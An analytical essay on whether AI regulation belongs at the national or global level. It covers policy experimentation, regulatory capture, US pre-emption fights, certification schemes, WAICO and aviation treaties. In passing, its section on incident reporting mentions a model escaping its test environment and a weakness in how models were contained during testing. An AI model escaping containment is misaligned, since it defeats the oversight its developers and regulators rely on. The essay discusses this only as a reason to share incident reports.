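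The simpler prediction that governments will wait for each other is more plausible. It is hard to believe that a government would choose an odd AI law just to stop its neighbours from copying it. Wiseman and Owen's *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* lists free riding and risk aversion among the reasons states experiment less than the "mythology of state laboratories" suggests.

### When a trial is informative

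Governments learn the most from trials of rules when harms are common, visible and reversible. Suppose a lax rule lets hiring software wrongly reject 2 percent of qualified applicants instead of 1 percent. Among 10,000 such applicants, that means 100 extra rejections. Auditors could detect the difference within months, and the government could then change the rule. In a letter defending state laws, the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) cited Utah, which passed a law on generative AI in 2024 and amended it a year later to cover mental health chatbots. This shows that a state can revise its rules quickly, though not that the revision worked.

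Rare disasters are much harder to learn from. Suppose five countries with strict rules each have a 1 percent chance of a disaster every year, while five with lax rules each have a 2 percent chance. After ten years, the chance that the lax countries have had more disasters than the strict ones is slightly less than 50 percent. The comparison could also mislead, because countries with many AI developers might have both stricter rules and more accidents. Wiseman and Owen therefore distinguish policy experiments by how well they control for such differences.

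If the disaster spreads across borders, Brandeis's condition also fails, because the trial puts everyone at risk. Governments can still learn from near misses, which are more common than disasters. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, revealed a weakness in how OpenAI contained its models during testing. Countries could therefore learn a lot by trying different rules for reporting incidents, even when trying different rules for releasing dangerous models would be reckless.

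### Local mistakes and shared ones

Having more regulators does not by itself reduce the expected number of people who live under a bad rule. If each regulator has a 10 percent chance of making a particular mistake, that mistake affects 10 percent of people on average, whether there is one regulator or ten of equal size. Having ten helps because people can compare them. West Germany and Britain allowed thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In the early 1960s, the American drug regulator withheld approval. Its decision spared most American children and showed other countries what a stricter review could prevent.

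By the same arithmetic, a single regime is better for dangers that depend on the weakest regulator. With ten independent regulators, the chance that at least one will make the mistake is 65 percent. If that mistake is to allow the public release of a model that helps people make biological weapons, good decisions by the other nine will not contain the danger.

National regulators may not make their mistakes independently. If one country has a 10 percent chance of making a mistake and nine others copy its rules, there is a 10 percent chance that all ten will make the same mistake. AI regulators are especially likely to share errors, because they get much of their information from the same few developers and may use the same published tests. Callander and Harstad's basic model assumes that one trial's success is unrelated to another's, so it probably overstates how much the world would learn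 from ten similar AI laws.

### Who would restrain a world regulator?

In Alesina and Spolaore's model, rulers who can ignore most of their subjects create countries that are too large. Officials at a world regulator would not collect taxes for themselves, but they might want bigger budgets, more authority or well-paid jobs in the industry later. If so, their interests would resemble those of the model's rulers, though this is an inference.

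In the earlier calculation, ten regimes were best if the average person would lose $1 a year under a single regime. The formula for self-serving rulers gives four or five regimes if officials choose the number and have to satisfy only a tenth of the public. Officials would choose a single regime only if they could ignore about 99.5 percent of people.

Officials could not create a world regulator themselves, because governments would make that decision. The danger would come once it existed, because it would answer to voters only indirectly and they would have nothing to compare it with, whereas they can replace a national government and compare its rules with those of other countries. Most people in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey did not know of any AI law in their own country, so few would be likely to notice a distant body's bad decisions.

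Under a global regime, AI companies would have only one regulator to win over. However, a larger jurisdiction can be harder to capture. Spolaore recalls James Madison's argument from 1787 that a majority would find it harder to impose its will on a minority in a larger and more diverse community. By the same reasoning, a company that dominates a small country's economy might have little influence over a body with 190 members.

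Having many national regulators also protects against regulatory capture less than one might expect, because a company that wants looser rules on training frontier models needs to persuade only the government of the country where it trains them. A world regulator might resist such a company better than that government would, since most of its member countries would have no developers to protect.

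### The dispute inside the United States

Americans are having a smaller version of this argument, over whether federal law should pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the technology trade group CCIA (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments, report incidents and protect whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also deal with the safety of frontier models.

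CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

The main federal attempts so far are as follows:

| Date | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | The Senate removed it from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1 |
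| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to challenge state laws in court | Colorado replaced its AI Act before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act, with three years of pre-emption | Its two sponsors introduced a bill on frontier models in July |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that federal law can override laws like Colorado's original Act | Still a proposal in late November |
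| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | In committee, with its pre-emption clause under revision |

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits. Its July version would also have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before Democrats take control of both chambers in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it then. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*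 (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but calls a federal standard possible.

The July version would largely have ended state experiments in those three areas. The November version would let states test stricter rules but not looser ones, so the country could more easily discover that the federal standard was too weak than that it was too strict. The Center for American Progress notes that the Clean Air Act already works this way, setting a federal baseline that states may exceed.

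Central rules can also build on what states have tried, as in Callander and Harstad's model. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, said the June draft would "elevate" leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to national standards. But SB 53 had been in force for only five months by then, very little time to learn whether it prevents rare disasters.

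The states are not fully independent laboratories either. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "closely related", so they provide less information than three different laws would. States also face common political pressure. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the administration pressed Republican allies in Florida and Utah not to regulate.

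More than one authority can enforce common rules. Under the July bill, state attorneys general could choose to receive safety reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If federal officials were reluctant to act against a company, a state could still act.

### What a federation can show about the world

In a 2025 draft paper, Aubrecht and Kovač compare the EU's mostly central approach with the mostly decentralised approach of the United States. They think the American approach is more likely to discover new ways of regulating AI, but also more likely to let harm spill across borders. They also think the two sides differ in how much risk they are willing to accept. They apply an existing economic framework and do not measure the results of either approach, so their comparison is best read as a prediction.

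The United States and the European Union can correct their members, but no global authority can do the same to a country. If Nevada allowed the release of a dangerous model, Congress could override the state's law, and the Supreme Court could settle a dispute between Nevada and the federal government. The EU also has common laws and a court, although its members may leave.

American states also share a free internal market and an army, so a developer in Texas can sell to Californians without crossing a customs border, and neither state fears that the other will use AI against it in a war. Countries can block foreign services and restrict exports, so some mistakes may spread less between countries than between states. But rivalry makes countries less likely to share what they learn.

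The American experience can therefore show how quickly legislators copy each other and how much it costs companies to follow different laws. Successful state experiments would be much weaker evidence that competing countries can manage catastrophic risks, because the states have a federal government to fall back on.

### Could a global regime run its own trials?

Supporters of a global regime can reply that it would learn more than competing governments do. It could choose ten countries at random, require 10 days of testing before release in five of them and 60 days in the others, and collect the same data everywhere. It could also pay for the trials, which would remove the reason to free ride. Callander and Harstad accept that a benevolent and powerful central government could order the best set of trials. A global regime could also forbid reckless trials where a mistake would be irreversible,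 whereas competing governments cannot forbid each other's trials.

But this requires a regulator that wants to discover its own mistakes. Officials whose rule has failed, or who have grown close to the industry, have good reason not to run a trial that would expose them. A rival government can try a different rule without their permission. Callander and Harstad make a related assumption, that the central government is "clumsy", because a perfect one would leave no case for decentralisation.

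This answer is much weaker for irreversible harms, because competing governments cannot safely learn about those by trial and error either. They can, however, provide a second opinion. Suppose two governments' laboratories each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous capability, and their errors are independent. If a developer needs both approvals before releasing a model anywhere, the chance of a mistaken release is 4 percent. If one approval is enough, the chance is 36 percent. A second regulator therefore reduces this risk only if the two governments agree that either can block a release.

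## Which AI rules does the trade-off place at which level?

Two governments can let each other block a dangerous AI release and still keep separate laws on everything else, so we have to apply the trade-off one rule at a time.

The three-region example suggests that a common rule is worthwhile if the cost it saves and the cross-border harm it removes exceed what people lose by living under a rule they disagree with. Whether governments adopt it depends on the states that could defeat it by refusing. Disagreement within countries and savings that a country could get by copying another should both count for little.

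An asterisk in the table marks an entry based mainly on judgement. The other entries draw on the figures, surveys and laws in earlier sections. All the levels in the last column are inferences.

| Rule | Shared cost saved | Disagreement between countries | Spillover | States that must consent | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on dangerous frontier capabilities | Small | Low in values, higher in beliefs* | Very large* | US and China now, perhaps more later | Global |
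| Testing methods | Large, but often available by copying | Low* | Helps other countries | None | Shared among willing regulators |
| Incident reporting | Moderate* | Low* | Helps other countries* | Host states | Global minimum standard |
| Monitoring of large compute | Moderate* | High between host states* | Large if it supports the limits above* | US, China and states with large foreign-used data centres | Agreement among host states |
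| Product liability | Small* | Moderate* | Small* | None | National |
| Political content | Small* | High | Small, except for campaigns aimed abroad* | None | National |
| Policing and biometrics | Small* | Moderate* | Small* | None | National |
| Use at work | Small* | Moderate* | Small* | None | National |
| Military use | None* | High between governments* | Very large* | Rival military powers | Treaties between rivals, one use at a time |

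### Reasons for the entries

IFP estimates that developing tests costs more than running them, so regulators save a lot by sharing methods. A government that dislikes a test can ignore it, so nobody has to consent. The exception is secret tests, which a few trusted laboratories would have to keep among themselves.

Incident reports are useful abroad because developers make similar mistakes. A regulator that learns how one model escaped its test environment can check whether local developers' test environments have the same weakness. But companies report to the government of the country where they operate, so governments must agree to share the reports. A minimum standard suits incident reporting well because even a short common report would help, and any country could ask for more.

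Monitoring data centres lets one government check whether another is keeping to a limit, so it does little good unless there is a limit. It also shows a rival how much compute a country has. The United States and China would have to accept that, as would countries where foreign companies rent computers, such as Malaysia.

A court can make a company compensate a local user under local law, wherever the company trained its model. Countries disagree about what each side should have to prove, and so do EU members. The EU's 2024 product liability directive covers software, but in 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate directive on AI liability because it expected no agreement. Liability is less of a deterrent against an enormous disaster, because the company could not pay the damages.

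The harm from a faulty police camera or an unfair hiring system falls mostly on people in the same country. In the seven-country experiment, people only modestly preferred international rules for policing and work. Some effects cross borders through trade, because a country that lets employers monitor workers closely may undercut its neighbours. Governments face the same problem with other labour law, which they have mostly kept national, with some international minimum standards.

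Rival armies don't want to share a laboratory, so a common rule on military AI saves nothing. But military AI could still do immense harm, for example if an automated system mistook an exercise for an attack. Each rule needs the consent of the states that would otherwise use the weapon, and they are more likely to agree to rules that each cover a single use.

### A limit on dangerous models

Suppose governments ban developers from publishing the weights of any model that gives serious help in making a biological weapon, and the ban costs $8 billion a year worldwide in lost products and profits, or $1 per person. A pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage, somewhat less than the International Monetary Fund's estimate of output lost to Covid-19, would cost $1,250 per person. Counting only money and not deaths, the ban is then worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by at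 least 1 in 1,250.

Sharing a regulator saves only cents per person, so the case for a global rule depends almost entirely on the spillover. Separate national rules would not prevent the spillover, because a single country with capable developers could make the other countries' rules ineffective by allowing publication.

The rule needs the consent of only a few states, but people in those states may lose more than the average person. Suppose each American loses $10, because Americans own much of the industry, and everyone else loses 60 cents. The average loss is still $1. If the rule lowers the yearly chance by 1 in 500, it is worth $2.50 to each person. The world gains on average, but each American is $7.50 worse off. A payment of about 33 cents from each person elsewhere would compensate the Americans.

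Host states might accept influence instead of money. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reserves seats on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. By contrast, Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, failed to bring in the United States without weighted voting. Extra votes for host states would move the common rule towards what those states want, so other countries would still be giving something up to get their consent.

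Governments that fear this danger also have less reason than those in the union model to vote for a weak common standard, because stricter European rules cannot protect them from an AI model published in another country.

Agreeing on which models to cover would be harder. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments address the same four functions in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else. Of the seventeen jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea define it by a property of the model itself and a numerical threshold. The rest use a written description or the kind of content the model produces. A rule based on a dangerous-capability test could avoid some of this disagreement if governments accepted the same test.

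### A rule on political content

Suppose governments are deciding whether chatbots may mock a national flag. If six developers each spend $1 million a year on a separate filter for each of 190 countries, the total is $1.14 billion, or about 14 cents per person. A common filter would save nearly all of that. National rules are better if the average person would lose more than 14 cents a year under a common rule, and many people would probably pay that much to avoid a foreign government's rule on political speech.

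The country people live in predicts their preferences about flags much better than their preferences about safety, and a chatbot's answer in Warsaw has little effect on anyone in Karachi.

The six filters would cost 10 cents per person in a country of 60 million, but $60 per person in Antigua and Barbuda. The government of a country that small would do better to choose among filters that developers already offer. The choice would still be national, and it would cost almost nothing.

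A rule against using AI to flood another country's election with false stories would have to be an agreement between governments, even if each kept its own rules on speech at home. The target country can regulate the chatbots its residents use, but it may have no power over the sender.

This result also assumes that a government wants roughly what its people want. A dictator's filter may protect only the dictator, and residents might prefer almost any foreign rule to it. In that case, the trade-off gives no reason to leave the rule to the national government. People who object to such filters usually appeal to human rights, which the model does not include.

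### The case for one institution

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examined the question using the history of international bodies. They concluded that a well-designed central institution covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that a badly designed one could be worse than many separate ones.

Some of their reasons match the trade-off. A single institution avoids duplicate work and makes it cheaper for poor countries to take part, since they can send officials to one meeting instead of several. On the other side, they argue that it is hard for an agreement to have both many members and strict rules. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left anyway.

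"Should AI Regulation Be Global or National?" also considers how long agreement takes, which the economic models leave out. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent. A round of talks that began in 1986 and ended with 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 percent. AI could change a great deal in seven and a half years, so a rule that needs only two or three signatures has a considerable advantage.

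Judging each rule separately can miss conflicts between regimes, as one of their arguments illustrates. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which created a problem for climate policy because they are powerful greenhouse gases. Two AI regimes could conflict in a similar way if one required companies to publish details of an incident and the other required them to keep dangerous test results secret. This is a reason to put frontier limits, incident reporting and compute monitoring under one body, since they concern the same companies and need the consent of largely the same states. It is a much weaker reason to add rules on political content or labour law.

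Cihon and colleagues add that a scattered system can be open to regulatory capture, because powerful companies can afford to send people to every meeting while smaller groups cannot.

### How certification answers free riding

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to make countries join an international system of AI regulation. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose laws and enforcement meet them, while national regulators would deal with the companies. Certified countries would refuse to import products built with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

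This removes the benefit of staying out, because a country without a certificate loses trade. But refusing trade also costs the country that refuses, so each member would prefer to leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that keeps buying from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate.

The three regions show how this could work, though the numbers are invented. Suppose the North is uncertified. The Centre would gain 1 by buying the North's AI and gains 2 from its trade with the South. If certification did not depend on enforcement, the Centre would buy and have 3. If it does, the Centre's gains are:

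| Centre's choice | South enforces | South does not enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the North's AI | 2 | 2 |
| Buy the North's AI | 1 | 3 |

The Centre does better to enforce the rule if it expects the South to do so, and to buy if it expects the South to give up. Certification thus makes each member willing to punish as long as it expects the others to, when otherwise none would want to. This arrangement is more robust than Barrett's ordinary treaty, but it can still collapse. Trager and colleagues accept that if a key state left, it could set off a cascade of other departures.

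The arrangement also works much better against a small country than against a host state. If the North's AI were worth 5 to the Centre, the Centre would buy it whatever the South did. Many countries depend on American models and chips roughly this much, so their threat to stop buying would be hard to believe.

In practice, then, host states have to be among the founders. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest beginning with a few major players, whose trade rules would draw in the rest. The 2023 proposal would ask a great deal of these states:

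- They would license frontier developers, large training runs and large data centres. The proposal's example thresholds are 10²⁴ operations for a model, a hundredth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act, and 1,000 chips for a data centre.
- Developers would have to give their regulator information before training a model, including the data and hardware they planned to use.
- Foreign auditors would judge whether the state enforced its own law.
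- The state would close its market, and possibly its chip exports, to uncertified countries, including allies.

In return, host states could keep commercial and security secrets at home, because their own regulators would inspect the companies. Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, which would give them most of the savings from size.

Some evidence supports tying safety to trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. But Trager and colleagues assumed that leading AI countries would soon have licensing or something close to it, and the United States still has no licensing law for an international body to certify.

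Certification fits the table's first row well, and it could include incident reports and compute monitoring. Trager and colleagues think certification could address harms as different as algorithmic bias and threats to public safety, although the union model is a reason to leave bias out.

### Proposals since 2025

In September 2025, a group of scientists and former politicians launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. The proposal is close to the limit in the first row. The UN has not taken it up as a treaty, and the international lawyer Magliveras (2026) wrote in August that no treaty on AI regulation was under discussion there.

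The stronger reason for a global AI rule is that the harm crosses borders, and only some AI harms do. Magliveras argues that AI needs regulation at the global level because private companies develop most of it. That reason does not justify making every rule global, since private companies also make cars and countries still set their own speed limits.

In July 2025, China proposed something different, a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that would cover a wide range of subjects. An article on Völkerrechtsblog proposes making it a treaty body with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The organisation that governments founded is weaker than that.

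### What exists in December 2026

| Arrangement | Members | Powers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Fewer than half of eligible states had signed and none had ratified by August 2026 | Binds states that ratify | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publishes assessments, makes no rules | Opportunities and risks of civilian AI |
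| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Discussion | Governance of civilian AI |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members | Joint tests and shared methods, no authority over companies | Testing advanced AI |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | A council that can take decisions, once the agreement is in force | Access to AI, training, standards and governance of civilian AI |
| US–China talks | Two | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents; a separate understanding on nuclear weapons | Advanced AI; human control of nuclear decisions |

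The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention to other countries in September 2024. The convention imposes legal obligations, but negotiators made trade-offs to reach consensus, according to the research project ENSURED. For example, each country can choose how to apply the convention to private companies, and it does not cover national defence.

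WAICO has grown quickly. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil and Serbia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Eight more signed at the end of the month (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

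Its council decides by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 founders ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 votes would then be enough for a decision. The agreement mentions aligning governance rules and technical standards, but China's stated aims leave a lot of room for national differences. In October, a foreign ministry spokesman said every country may "seek a development path suited to its national conditions", according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).

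### Do broader bodies have fewer members?

The union model predicts that a body covering more subjects will attract fewer countries, but the UN Dialogue and the US–China talks seem to show the opposite. The Dialogue covers almost everything outside the military and is open to every UN member, while the talks cover very little and include only two countries.

This is probably because most of them do not make members follow a common policy. A country can join a discussion and ignore its conclusions. WAICO's broad and fairly open agenda should deter members, but they can leave with a year's notice and so far have no strict rules to obey. The Council of Europe convention, which has the clearest legal obligations, still had no ratifications almost two years after it opened for signature. This pattern fits the choice between breadth and depth better than the choice between scope and membership,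 though six cases are too few to test either.

The prediction that members will have similar preferences fits the evidence somewhat better. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 WAICO members, with 16 from Asia, 13 from Africa, 5 from Latin America and the Caribbean and 3 from Europe. None are in the G7, a group of large, rich democracies. Most have limited AI industries and want better access to the technology. The network of safety institutes began in 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya is the only country on both lists. Alliances may explain this split just as well as preferences about AI do, since governments friendly to China were more likely to accept its invitation.

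The gap in membership is a serious problem for the most dangerous models. China belongs only to WAICO and the United States only to the network, so neither body can set a rule that binds both main host states. That leaves the task to the talks between the two countries.

### Three aviation treaties

Civil aviation allows a better comparison, because governments negotiated three treaties of different scope at one conference in Chicago in 1944:

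| Treaty | What members agree to | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on International Civil Aviation | Common technical and safety rules, and an organisation (ICAO) to set standards | 193 |
| Transit Agreement | Letting each other's airlines fly over and stop for fuel | More than 130 |
| Transport Agreement | Also letting them carry passengers and goods commercially | 11 |

Membership falls sharply as the treaties reach further into commerce. Countries agreed that aircraft should be safe, but they disagreed about how much of the market to give foreign airlines, and they settled that mostly through bilateral deals. If all three agreements had been one treaty, many of the 193 countries would probably have stayed out.

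The aviation convention sets standards on many subjects, including pilots' licences, navigation and accident investigation. These subjects serve a purpose that the members share, and the convention leaves out military aircraft. A country can also give notice that it departs from a standard. For AI, this suggests that the number of subjects an agreement covers matters less than whether any of them would make an important country refuse to join.

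Aviation is also one of the models for certification. ICAO audits countries' safety systems but does not ground aircraft itself. The United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulator falls short of ICAO standards, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if the licences meet those standards. A country that wants its airlines to fly abroad therefore has a strong reason to comply, even if it cares little about foreign passengers.

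Certification would be harder for AI than for aviation, for two reasons. First, Trager and colleagues note that the interests of the most powerful countries were closer together in aviation and nuclear power than they are in AI. Second, a government can refuse to let an unsafe airliner land, and can similarly block a company that sells access to a model from its own data centres, but it cannot block weights that people have already downloaded. A certification system would therefore have to stop a dangerous model before its developer published the weights.
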